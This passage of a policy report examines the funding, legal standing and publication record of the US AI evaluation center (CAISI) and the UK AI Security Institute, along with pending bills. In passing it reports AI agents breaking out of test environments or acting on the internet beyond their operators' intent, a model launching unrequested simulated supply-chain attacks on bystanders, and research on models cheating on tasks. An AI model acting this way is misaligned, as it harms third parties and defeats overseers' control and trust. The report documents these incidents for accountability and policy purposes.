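Fall's resignation, after about three months in the job, became public on 20 July. Straight Arrow News counted him as the third head of AI testing the administration had lost in about a year. Commerce said it might name a permanent director within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, when the Associated Press published its article, the director of NIST was still filling in.

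In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press, which doesn't name the members or describe any reply. The center's assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already on NIST's website by then, so the question makes more sense if it was about American models.

The center's new name came from the president. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" on their websites and in their reports and letters. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and the order changes no statute, but it gave the president's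 science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and also put innovation ahead of standards, which the change of term didn't require. The renaming doesn't show who was in charge of the tests.

On the day Trump signed the order, he and the heads of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. A few days after the signing, the president announced a new body to lead on AI (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge.

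On 12 October, The Information, citing a White House official, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

This explanation fits the confusion in June, when officials outside CAISI decided what to do about models it had just tested. It fits less well with the claim that Kratsios and Cairncross had co-managed the center since April. If they had, any coordination problems arose partly under their management. Both claims come from unnamed officials, one at the White House and one at Commerce, who each had a reason to blame the other side.

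The Associated Press article of 8 November doesn't name the White House office that center staff were asked to report to. This informal arrangement may be the October plan put into practice, or a looser one that replaced it.

Supporters argue that being closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since in June CAISI had sound technical knowledge but too little access to the people making decisions. There is a precedent in Britain, where the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister. More money is less certain, because Congress has to approve any budget increase the White House requests.

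Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House would politicize the center's decisions, or that its findings would be altered or muted to please technology companies. No account so far describes an altered finding. The fear about technology companies also doesn't match what happened in June, when security officials asked for silence and OpenAI argued for a stronger CAISI.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, offered an explanation that fits better. He thinks the choice of Clayton and of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for the new force shows that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights would then get less attention, and the public would depend more on evaluators that the companies hire and whose access the companies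 can limit or end.

In late November the center's page at NIST still described it as a NIST center that leads unclassified evaluations. The page lists Kratsios's office among the agencies the center coordinates with and doesn't mention Cairncross's. By the middle of the month the center had also published a new guide to preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The guide gives advice on good practice, the kind of work Kratsios had said in January the center should concentrate on.

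## Money, staff and legal authority of the US center

CAISI runs on about $10 million a year, and no statute requires it to exist. In 2026 several members of Congress backed bills that would make the center harder to abolish, but none of the main ones would stop an administration from removing its director or keeping its assessments private.

### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally pays for federal work in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates a body, gives it duties and permits spending on it, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a separate law, usually passed every year, that supplies the money. If Congress authorizes $20 million for an office and appropriates $10 million, the office has $10 million to spend. If it appropriates nothing, the office exists in law but can't pay anyone.

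Congress has funded CAISI every year but has not passed a law creating it, so a Commerce Secretary could close it by announcement, just as Lutnick renamed it and changed its work in June 2025.

An appropriation gives the center some protection, because an agency can't freely spend the money on anything other than the purpose stated in the appropriation. But an appropriation normally covers one year, and it doesn't have to specify who runs the center or what the center may publish.

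If a statute established the center and listed its duties, closing it or dropping a duty would take an act of Congress. An administration could still leave the director's job empty or do a listed duty badly.

### The budget, and Britain's

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the latest sum as "up to" $10 million, so the center could receive less. Over that period, the center went from having published nothing to completing more than 40 evaluations.

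The center has also reportedly received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for new technology. Spread over two years, the loan adds $5 million a year.

The loan probably explains why press accounts disagree about the gap with Britain. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while other accounts say eight times. If CAISI has $15 million a year with the loan, "almost six times" implies a British budget of a little under $90 million. Take $86 million as an example:

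86 ÷ 15 = 5.7

86 ÷ 10 = 8.6

Both ratios can be right because the lower one is based on what the center could spend in a year when it had the loan, and the higher one on what Congress gave it. If Congress doubled the appropriation to $20 million, Britain would still have more than four times as much.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer. Using the lower ratio, it has up to nearly twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing, outside contractors or higher pay.

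The Commerce Department spends far more on promoting business than on CAISI. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a draft spending bill, lists $590 million for the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. That is 59 times what CAISI received in 2026, though the comparison is a bit unfair because an export agency needs offices and staff around the world.

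Congress decides CAISI's appropriation and gave the center the same amount under a Democratic president and a Republican one, so its funding doesn't show that the Commerce Department deprived it of money. A shortage of money also explains some of the gaps in the center's work more simply than pressure from Commerce does. A small staff that has to test several American models and monitor Chinese ones will leave some questions unexamined, whatever the commerce secretary wants.

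### Hiring limits

At a House hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources." He said people who can test frontier models can easily earn more at private companies, so the government needs to attract them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service. In January he had wanted the center to concentrate on standards, but he was now asking for money to do "testing and evaluation of these models".

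Ordinary federal pay scales make it difficult to recruit technical experts. NIST can already hire up to 15 of them outside the usual rules on appointments and pay, but this authority is temporary and covers the whole agency. The main House bill would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 such experts for CAISI, each paid up to the vice president's salary of roughly $290,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $4.4 million before benefits, more than two fifths of CAISI's current appropriation.

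The limit applies only to these special hires. The secretary could employ any number of other staff on normal terms if there were money to pay them. CAISI is small, but Transformer reported that its technical staff is widely regarded as among the best in Washington. Paul Christiano still led its AI safety work in July, but hiring more people like him is difficult.

### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

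Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with three other Republicans and a Democrat. A week later the House Science Committee approved an amended version.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The name would be new, but the initials would still be CAISI.

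Under the bill, the center would measure the risks of AI to national and economic security, help companies and agencies share information about those risks, and support American leadership in AI. In 2025 Lutnick gave the center a similar combined mandate to measure risks and support American leadership, but a later secretary could drop either part. If the bill passed, only Congress could separate them.

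The detailed duties are mostly about security. The director would have to:

- test and improve defences against seven listed threats, including jailbreaks, stolen data and hidden instructions that hijack a model;
- set up voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified evaluations, covering cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- evaluate systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare the two countries' abilities;
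- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and find out whether companies are adopting them.

Loss of control is not among the listed threats or weapons risks. The director could still study it as a national security risk, and Obernolte evidently expects the center to do so. At the July hearing he cited the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face as proof of "the urgency of CAISI's mission". But an administration could skip such tests without violating any specific instruction.

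The bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority." The House Science Committee presented this as preserving NIST's nonregulatory role. Developers would take part by choice, as they do now.

Under the confidentiality clause, nobody could use a freedom of information request to obtain information that a developer gave the center, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities.

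Under that last rule, if a company gave CAISI an unreleased model and technical details that helped show the model was dangerous, the Commerce Department might be unable to use those details to justify an export-control order like the one it issued against Anthropic in June. The rule would encourage companies to be frank with the testers, as intended, but it would also make the testers less useful to the officials who have to act.

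Under the bill, the director "may" publish evaluations of American and foreign systems as he or she thinks appropriate. The bill does not forbid the secretary or the White House from telling the director not to publish them. It also requires the center's publications to go through NIST's internal review where practicable, which should help catch errors but does not guarantee that a report is published.

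Together, the clauses on publication and confidentiality would favour reports on Chinese models. The center can download an open-weight Chinese model, so it has no information from the developer to protect. With an unreleased American model, it would have to distinguish its own test scores, which it could arguably publish, from anything the company had provided, and lawyers could disagree about how to separate the two. Since 2025 CAISI has published full evaluations only of Chinese models, and the bill would do little to change the incentives behind that.

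The bill would have the secretary, acting through NIST's head, appoint a director within three months. It requires the director to have suitable experience but sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal. The White House forced out Collin Burns after four days, and the bill would not prevent another such removal.

The bill would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments to the National Security Council and the president's science office without going through the Commerce Secretary. In June, when officials argued over Anthropic's models, CAISI's head was mostly peripheral to the discussion. A legal right to attend might have helped, although officials can still have the substantive discussion elsewhere.

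The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total, but it would expire five years after taking effect. If the president signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, about two months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money.

The secretary of commerce "may" study moving the center out of NIST but doesn't have to. The study would consider moving it to another Commerce Department agency or making it a separate agency within the department. It would not consider moving the center outside Commerce, as some critics want. The secretary would decide whether to hold the study and could gain or lose control as a result, though the center would still answer to the secretary under either option.

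The bill changed in the days before the vote. A draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* dated 16 June required the center to consult AI developers and then publish its standards, guidelines and best practices. The committee's version dropped both requirements. The draft also left NIST and the center to define which systems the center would focus on. The committee's version requires them to do so in coordination with the president's science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. The center would stay inside Commerce, but the White House and the security agencies would gain a formal say in its scope.

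### Three other proposals

Two rival bills would also write the center into law. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 3952 in February 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 8516 in April, with Obernolte as his cosponsor. The table compares them with the version of H.R. 9363 that left committee.

| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | H.R. 8516 |
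|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | NIST |
| Money authorized for the center | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–32 | No sum in the center's section | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only |
| Expiry | After 5 years | None for the center | After 6 years |
| Protects the director's tenure | No | No | No |
| Protects the right to publish assessments | No, the director may publish | No, NIST's director may release combined, anonymous data | No, but it has a scientific integrity clause |

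The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) is closest to NIST's traditional work. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Its 17 listed functions range from testing methods to a list of occupations workers should train for. A separate programme, run jointly by NIST and the Energy Department, would test for dangerous abilities such as autonomous cyber attacks, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories.

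Under the Senate bill, companies would decide which of their material was confidential, and only the company and the center could see that material. CAISI now shares findings on national security with other agencies, so the restriction could make its work harder. It might also keep security agencies from taking over the center's relationship with developers. The bill would raise NIST's limit on special technical hires from 15 to 30.

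The House's *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, 2026) would make NIST's director, or someone the director chose, the head of the center. That resembles the temporary arrangement since Chris Fall resigned, and it would tie the center's leadership to a post that the president fills. But the bill also has the best provision on suppressed findings. It would hold the center to scientific integrity policies under a 2007 law that Congress wrote partly to stop agencies from suppressing or distorting research. Staff, outside researchers and members of the public could report violations anonymously.

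This isn't a right to publish, and an official could still withhold an assessment on security grounds and argue that doing so was not suppression. But staff at the center would have a recognized way to object, and their complaints would leave a record that Congress or an inspector could examine.

The most ambitious plan was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would reportedly give the center $100 million a year and place it in Commerce but outside NIST. Far more controversial parts of the draft would codify existing programmes and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

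As a single bill, the draft might have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its sponsors therefore split it up. H.R. 9363, the bill that covers the center, has a fifth of the draft's money and replaces the move out of NIST with an optional study. It includes no protection for the director or for publication, and Roll Call's short description of the larger draft doesn't mention any.

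Obernolte tried to restore the money in committee. He called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed giving CAISI $100 million a year, more than the British budget of $86 million. He also proposed removing the limit on expert hires, but withdrew both amendments, saying the right numbers weren't yet clear. Chairman Brian Babin supported an increase but didn't want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million. The shortage of money therefore doesn't come from open opposition on this committee, which can only authorize spending. The appropriators have to provide the money.

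### Where the bills and the money stand

The Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June. According to Saxena, the House had not voted on any bill in the package it belongs to by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the bills might go to the House floor in December as one combined measure.

Obernolte had until early January, when the Congress ends and bills that haven't passed die. His party will then lose control of the agenda, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan was already rewriting the bill that contains the Great American AI Act's frontier safety rules, and might advance it without Obernolte. The new majority could help CAISI get more money, because Lofgren supports it, but H.R. 9363 would have to be reintroduced.

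Congress often adds unrelated measures to the annual defence bill to pass them quickly. In late 2026, much of the argument over the bill concerned controls on selling AI chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe the negotiations but don't mention any provision for CAISI.

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 appropriation, although the fiscal year had begun in October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill in May by 32 votes to 28. According to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026), the bill would cut science agencies, including NIST, by 31%. If CAISI's budget were cut by the same percentage, it would have $6.9 million. Mondaq expected negotiators to soften the cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its version in draft on 12 November.

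When Congress misses its budget deadline, it passes a stopgap that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's rate. The White House had already sent Congress a list of exemptions for the next stopgap, mostly for weapons, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. At the old rate, CAISI would continue on about $10 million a year, the amount it received in 2024, before it tested its first frontier model.

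A November bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for powerful AI models. The National Security Agency, rather than the US center, would review the models before release. Companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

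## The UK institute inside the technology department

Britain's AI Security Institute, the world's best-funded evaluator, belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) from November 2023 until July 2026. DSIT existed to promote technology, yet the institute kept publishing tests of American models after CAISI had mostly stopped. This makes it the main counter-example to the claim that a growth ministry will restrict what its evaluators publish. However, several of its most awkward publications of 2026 came out after it had left the department.

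### From taskforce to directorate

Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in spring 2023, gave it £100 million, and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on. The institute's mission, according to an archived copy of its first GOV.UK page, *AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. It worked mainly for the government, which wanted to know what advances to expect.

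According to Mint's September 2026 column *AI oversight*, the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. The institute's annual budget is about £66 million, several times CAISI's, so the £240 million would last about three and a half years. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission. Its members may respect the institute's work, but they may also prefer voluntary testing to binding regulation.

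The institute has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its leadership has changed several times. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director, as Transformer first reported. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

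Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She then gave up both jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building the institute and for "establishing AI Growth Zones across the UK." The official who led the institute's technical work had therefore also helped to attract data centres, although formally the institute was responsible only for safety and the ministry above it for growth.

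Narayan was a junior minister at DSIT until Andy Burnham abolished the department in July 2026. He now attends cabinet, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that he holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new business department. The institute has therefore left one growth ministry, but its minister also serves in another. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random. In late November, four months after DSIT was abolished, the institute's website still described it as part of the department, which may mean the move changed little about its daily work.

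### What the parent department controls

The AI Security Institute described itself as a directorate of DSIT, which means it is a division of the department. It can't sign a contract or go to court in its own name, and its staff are civil servants who answer, through their managers, to a minister.

The main difficulty in hiring is pay. According to Mint, many of the staff took a pay cut to join. Those who come from the companies they test bring friendships and habits with them, and perhaps the prospect of a future job there, although a tester who has never worked at a frontier developer would probably do the job worse. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, raised a related worry about more senior people. He asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies. He was writing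 about Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for AI and growth and had resigned as chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency.

Ministers' control over what the institute publishes is harder to see. The institute publishes technical reports on its own website under its own name, and no account so far describes a minister blocking one. But staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if a minister had blocked a report.

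That control was most visible in November 2026. On the 29th the directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked the institute to publish it that afternoon.

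A prime minister can ask for delay as well as publication. This letter was useful to Burnham because he wanted the G20 countries to agree an accord on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. Its release shows that the institute can give blunt warnings, but not that a warning would be published if it embarrassed him.

Parliament mostly deals with the institute through ministers. In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked how DSIT defined loss of control. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the department that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was researching it. Select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs who examine the government's work, can also ask to meet the institute's staff, but the institute can be slow to answer. In a letter to de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a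 meeting was not confirmed until September.

The break-up of DSIT is the most likely excuse. On 4 September the science committee sent the minister its own questions about AI safety, addressed to him at both of his departments (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### The promise of a statute

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation to make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning a public organization that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. This would have addressed much of the criticism of its position inside DSIT.

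Two years later there was no such law. In September, Narayan told Parliament about a cyber security bill and several new programmes but mentioned no bill for the institute (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, criticised the plans for giving nobody new regulatory powers, setting no deadlines and requiring nothing of AI developers.

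The most far-reaching bill before Parliament would ban the development of superintelligent systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the campaign group ControlAI drafted it and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September. Private members' bills like this one rarely pass without the government's help.

A statute could protect the institute from its own ministers by fixing a director's term or guaranteeing publication. It could also require a test before a company could sell a model in Britain. It would do less about the problem that appeared in September 2026, when Washington asked American companies to hold models back, because a British law can't force the US government to let a model leave the country.

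### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter ten days later to Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, Computer Weekly reported.

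Kyle also presented the change as good for business. Fortune (2025) quoted him calling it a logical next step, "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". But in the same announcement, reprinted in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, he insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The announcement also quoted Hogarth as saying that the focus had been on security from the start.

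Kyle's claim that the work wasn't changing could be true only if the institute had been doing little on bias, in which case the government was dropping a promise rather than existing work. Critics still took the change seriously. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the loss of the focus on bias, and others saw a turn from safety towards national security.

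The table compares the institute's topics before and after the renaming.

| Topic | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Tested, and named as central |
| Loss of control | Named at the launch as an extreme risk | Kept; a main theme of the November 2026 letter |
| Influence on people's opinions | Studied as an effect on society | Kept; includes large experiments on persuasion, published in *Science* |
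| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No separate team | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias | Named at the launch as a social harm | Dropped |

On this reading, the renaming changed less than its critics feared. The institute kept loss of control on its agenda, although people eager to promote AI dismiss that risk more often than any other. It also kept persuasion, which is close to politics and could easily have been dropped along with free speech. The institute has also published research on models that cheat on tasks, which suggests, according to Mondaq, that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

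The institute lost its most ordinary topic, bias. Bias matters most in everyday products, such as software that sorts job applications, and a government body that measured it might have discouraged businesses from buying them. The loss is consistent with the influence of a growth ministry, but also with two other explanations.

One possible explanation for the change is American pressure, or the wish to avoid it. Three days before Kyle's speech, Vice-President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that governments were too cautious about AI, and Fortune found Kyle's message similar. Another is the influence of the security agencies. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* listed the institute's partners under the new name as the defence ministry's laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the wider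 national security community. Kyle used growth to justify the change, but all the new work was on security and crime.

### Courting companies and testing them

DSIT had a large growth programme of its own. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, made 50 recommendations for building and using more AI in Britain. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that the department led much of the work and describes plans for more computing infrastructure, British-controlled computing capacity and AI Growth Zones.

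DSIT also signed agreements with three of the companies whose models the institute tests. None of them was a contract to buy anything.

- The Anthropic agreement came out on the day of the renaming. The department's new Sovereign AI unit, whose job was to build up British AI, negotiated it. The two sides would look at how AI could improve public services and help scientists, while Anthropic continued to work with the institute on security.
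- OpenAI signed in July 2025. It would explore investing in British data centres and putting its models to use in public services, and it would share more technical information with the institute.
- Google DeepMind's agreement followed in December 2025. It offered British scientists early access to research tools and promised an automated laboratory in Britain. The institute signed its own research memorandum with the company at about the same time.

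Each of these deals gave the department something to announce and the institute something it needed. No law requires developers to hand over their models, so DSIT's ability to offer customers, sites and goodwill may have been the institute's best bargaining tool. An independent tester would have had only its expertise to offer. This is the strongest argument for keeping the two jobs in one department, and people who want to move evaluators out of economic ministries don't always answer it.

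The drawback is that a minister who has just announced a deal alongside a company's chief executive has a reason to dislike a bad test result. Without suppressing the result, he could ask whether the report might wait until after a visit, or whether next quarter's tests should concentrate on something else. Officials who knew about the deal might make these changes without being asked.

In evidence to MPs, Narayan rejected the idea that the aims conflict and spoke of treating adoption and innovation "in sync with the question of trust, security and safety," according to the UK Parliament transcript. Ministers tend to present the aims as one policy. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release. He then mentioned £1.6 billion for British AI, including £500 million to invest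 directly in British companies (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government has continued to combine AI promotion and safety since DSIT ceased to exist. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents AI for growth, support for British firms and protection from AI threats as one package. The package includes £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

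Credits are useful because defenders need good models too. But the institute also tests those companies on biosecurity, and a government that relies on their gifts for its defences has one more reason to stay on good terms with them.

### What the institute published in 2026

If DSIT's deals had softened the institute's work, its results should show it. The table lists the institute's main publications on American models and on its own conduct, and its parent department when each was published.

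| 2026 | Publication | Parent | Who might have wanted it kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview | DSIT | Possibly Anthropic |
| May | Estimate of how fast cyber abilities are growing | DSIT | Nobody obvious |
| August | Investigation of its own AI agent's actions on the internet | Cabinet Office | The institute |
| September | Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Cabinet Office | OpenAI |
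| November | Letter to the prime minister | Cabinet Office | Developers in a hurry |

The Mythos Preview tests are the best evidence about DSIT. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute later also used to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The simulated network had no defenders in either test, so the result applies more to weakly protected companies than to banks.

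On 15 April, a week after Anthropic announced the model, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned companies that new AI models could do hacking work that once "required rare expertise". Liz Kendall was then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis was a Cabinet Office minister. According to Quinn, a journalist who covered the letter, it cited the institute's finding that AI cyber abilities were doubling every four months. Kendall was responsible for AI growth, but she still publicised the most worrying result from her department's own evaluator.

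Narayan's September statement gives a slower rate, from the institute's May publication. That publication estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, though most recent models were well ahead of the trend. Over a year, task length grows about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five months and 8-fold if it doubles every four.

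Publishing the Mythos results was relatively easy for DSIT because Anthropic had already announced that the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. A government report confirming this made the company look truthful and ahead of its rivals. The ministers' letter told businesses to improve their security, which helps British security firms and does Anthropic no harm. A better test of DSIT would have been a report that a partner's safeguards had failed, published before the company had fixed them. The institute found weaknesses in safeguards, but the public learned of many of them from the developers' own documents.

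In August the institute had to report that, during an evaluation, one of its own AI agents had taken actions on the internet that its operators hadn't intended. The agent had internet access by design, unlike the agents in some of the companies' incidents that summer, which had broken out of closed environments or used connections left open by mistake. Narayan told Parliament that the institute stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. It then began tightening internet access, monitoring its tests in real time and isolating its agents better.

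Narayan told MPs that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" the summer's incidents, including the institute's. The institute had not taken precautions that the government's own cyber agency already recommended. Publishing the investigation was good practice, but keeping it secret would also have been risky, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar failures and people outside the institute were affected.

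The institute's September report on GPT-6 Astra was its most awkward for a company. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, tampering with software or services they relied on, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, and the public version has the filters.

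The finding concerned the model's behaviour as well as its skill. A company can advertise that its model is good at hacking, but not that the model attacks bystanders without instructions. The institute published the finding on 28 September, over three weeks after OpenAI started releasing the model, so it did not delay the release. DSIT can't take credit for the publication, because the institute had left the department two months earlier. The report shows that a government with growth ambitions and an OpenAI partnership can publish such a finding, but not what Kendall's department would have done with it.

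### The security services and Washington

The institute's standing may come more from its ties to the security services than from its parent department. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, works with it on cyber risks and advised it on securing its own tests after the August incident. Transformer attributed the institute's influence partly to such partnerships. A minister for growth can more easily ignore a warning from a small research team than one that the intelligence agencies take seriously.

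In the United States, security officials asked CAISI to stop publishing in June 2026, which suggests that this kind of backing can lead to limits on publication. The UK institute has the same ties but has so far published regularly. One reason may be that the NCSC's job includes giving public advice to businesses, which it can't do if the evidence is secret. Security work does affect which risks get attention, as the institute's shift away from bias in 2025 shows.

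The institute is most exposed to decisions made outside the UK government. It had early access to Mythos and Fable in the spring, but not to Mythos 5.1. In a September letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute passed on Anthropic's explanation that no organization outside the United States had that model. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month for Anthropic.

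Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked access for testers abroad. Only a request has been confirmed. The companies could in theory have refused it, but few would have wanted to after the administration's treatment of Anthropic in June.

By 12 October the institute was testing new models again. Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. The institute had lost access to new models despite DSIT's growth deals and its own technical reputation, and regained it only after the prime minister's office, diplomats and the King became involved.

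## Japan: the industry ministry, nuclear safety and AI safety

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) once housed the country's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), while also promoting nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The government took nuclear regulation away from METI the following year. In February 2024 the government put its new AI evaluator in an agency that METI helps to supervise.

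### What the Fukushima commission found

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. Its ten members included doctors, scientists, lawyers and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In its July 2012 report, quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, it called the accident "manmade" and "the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". It blamed the way Japan organized and regulated the nuclear industry more than the competence of any individual.

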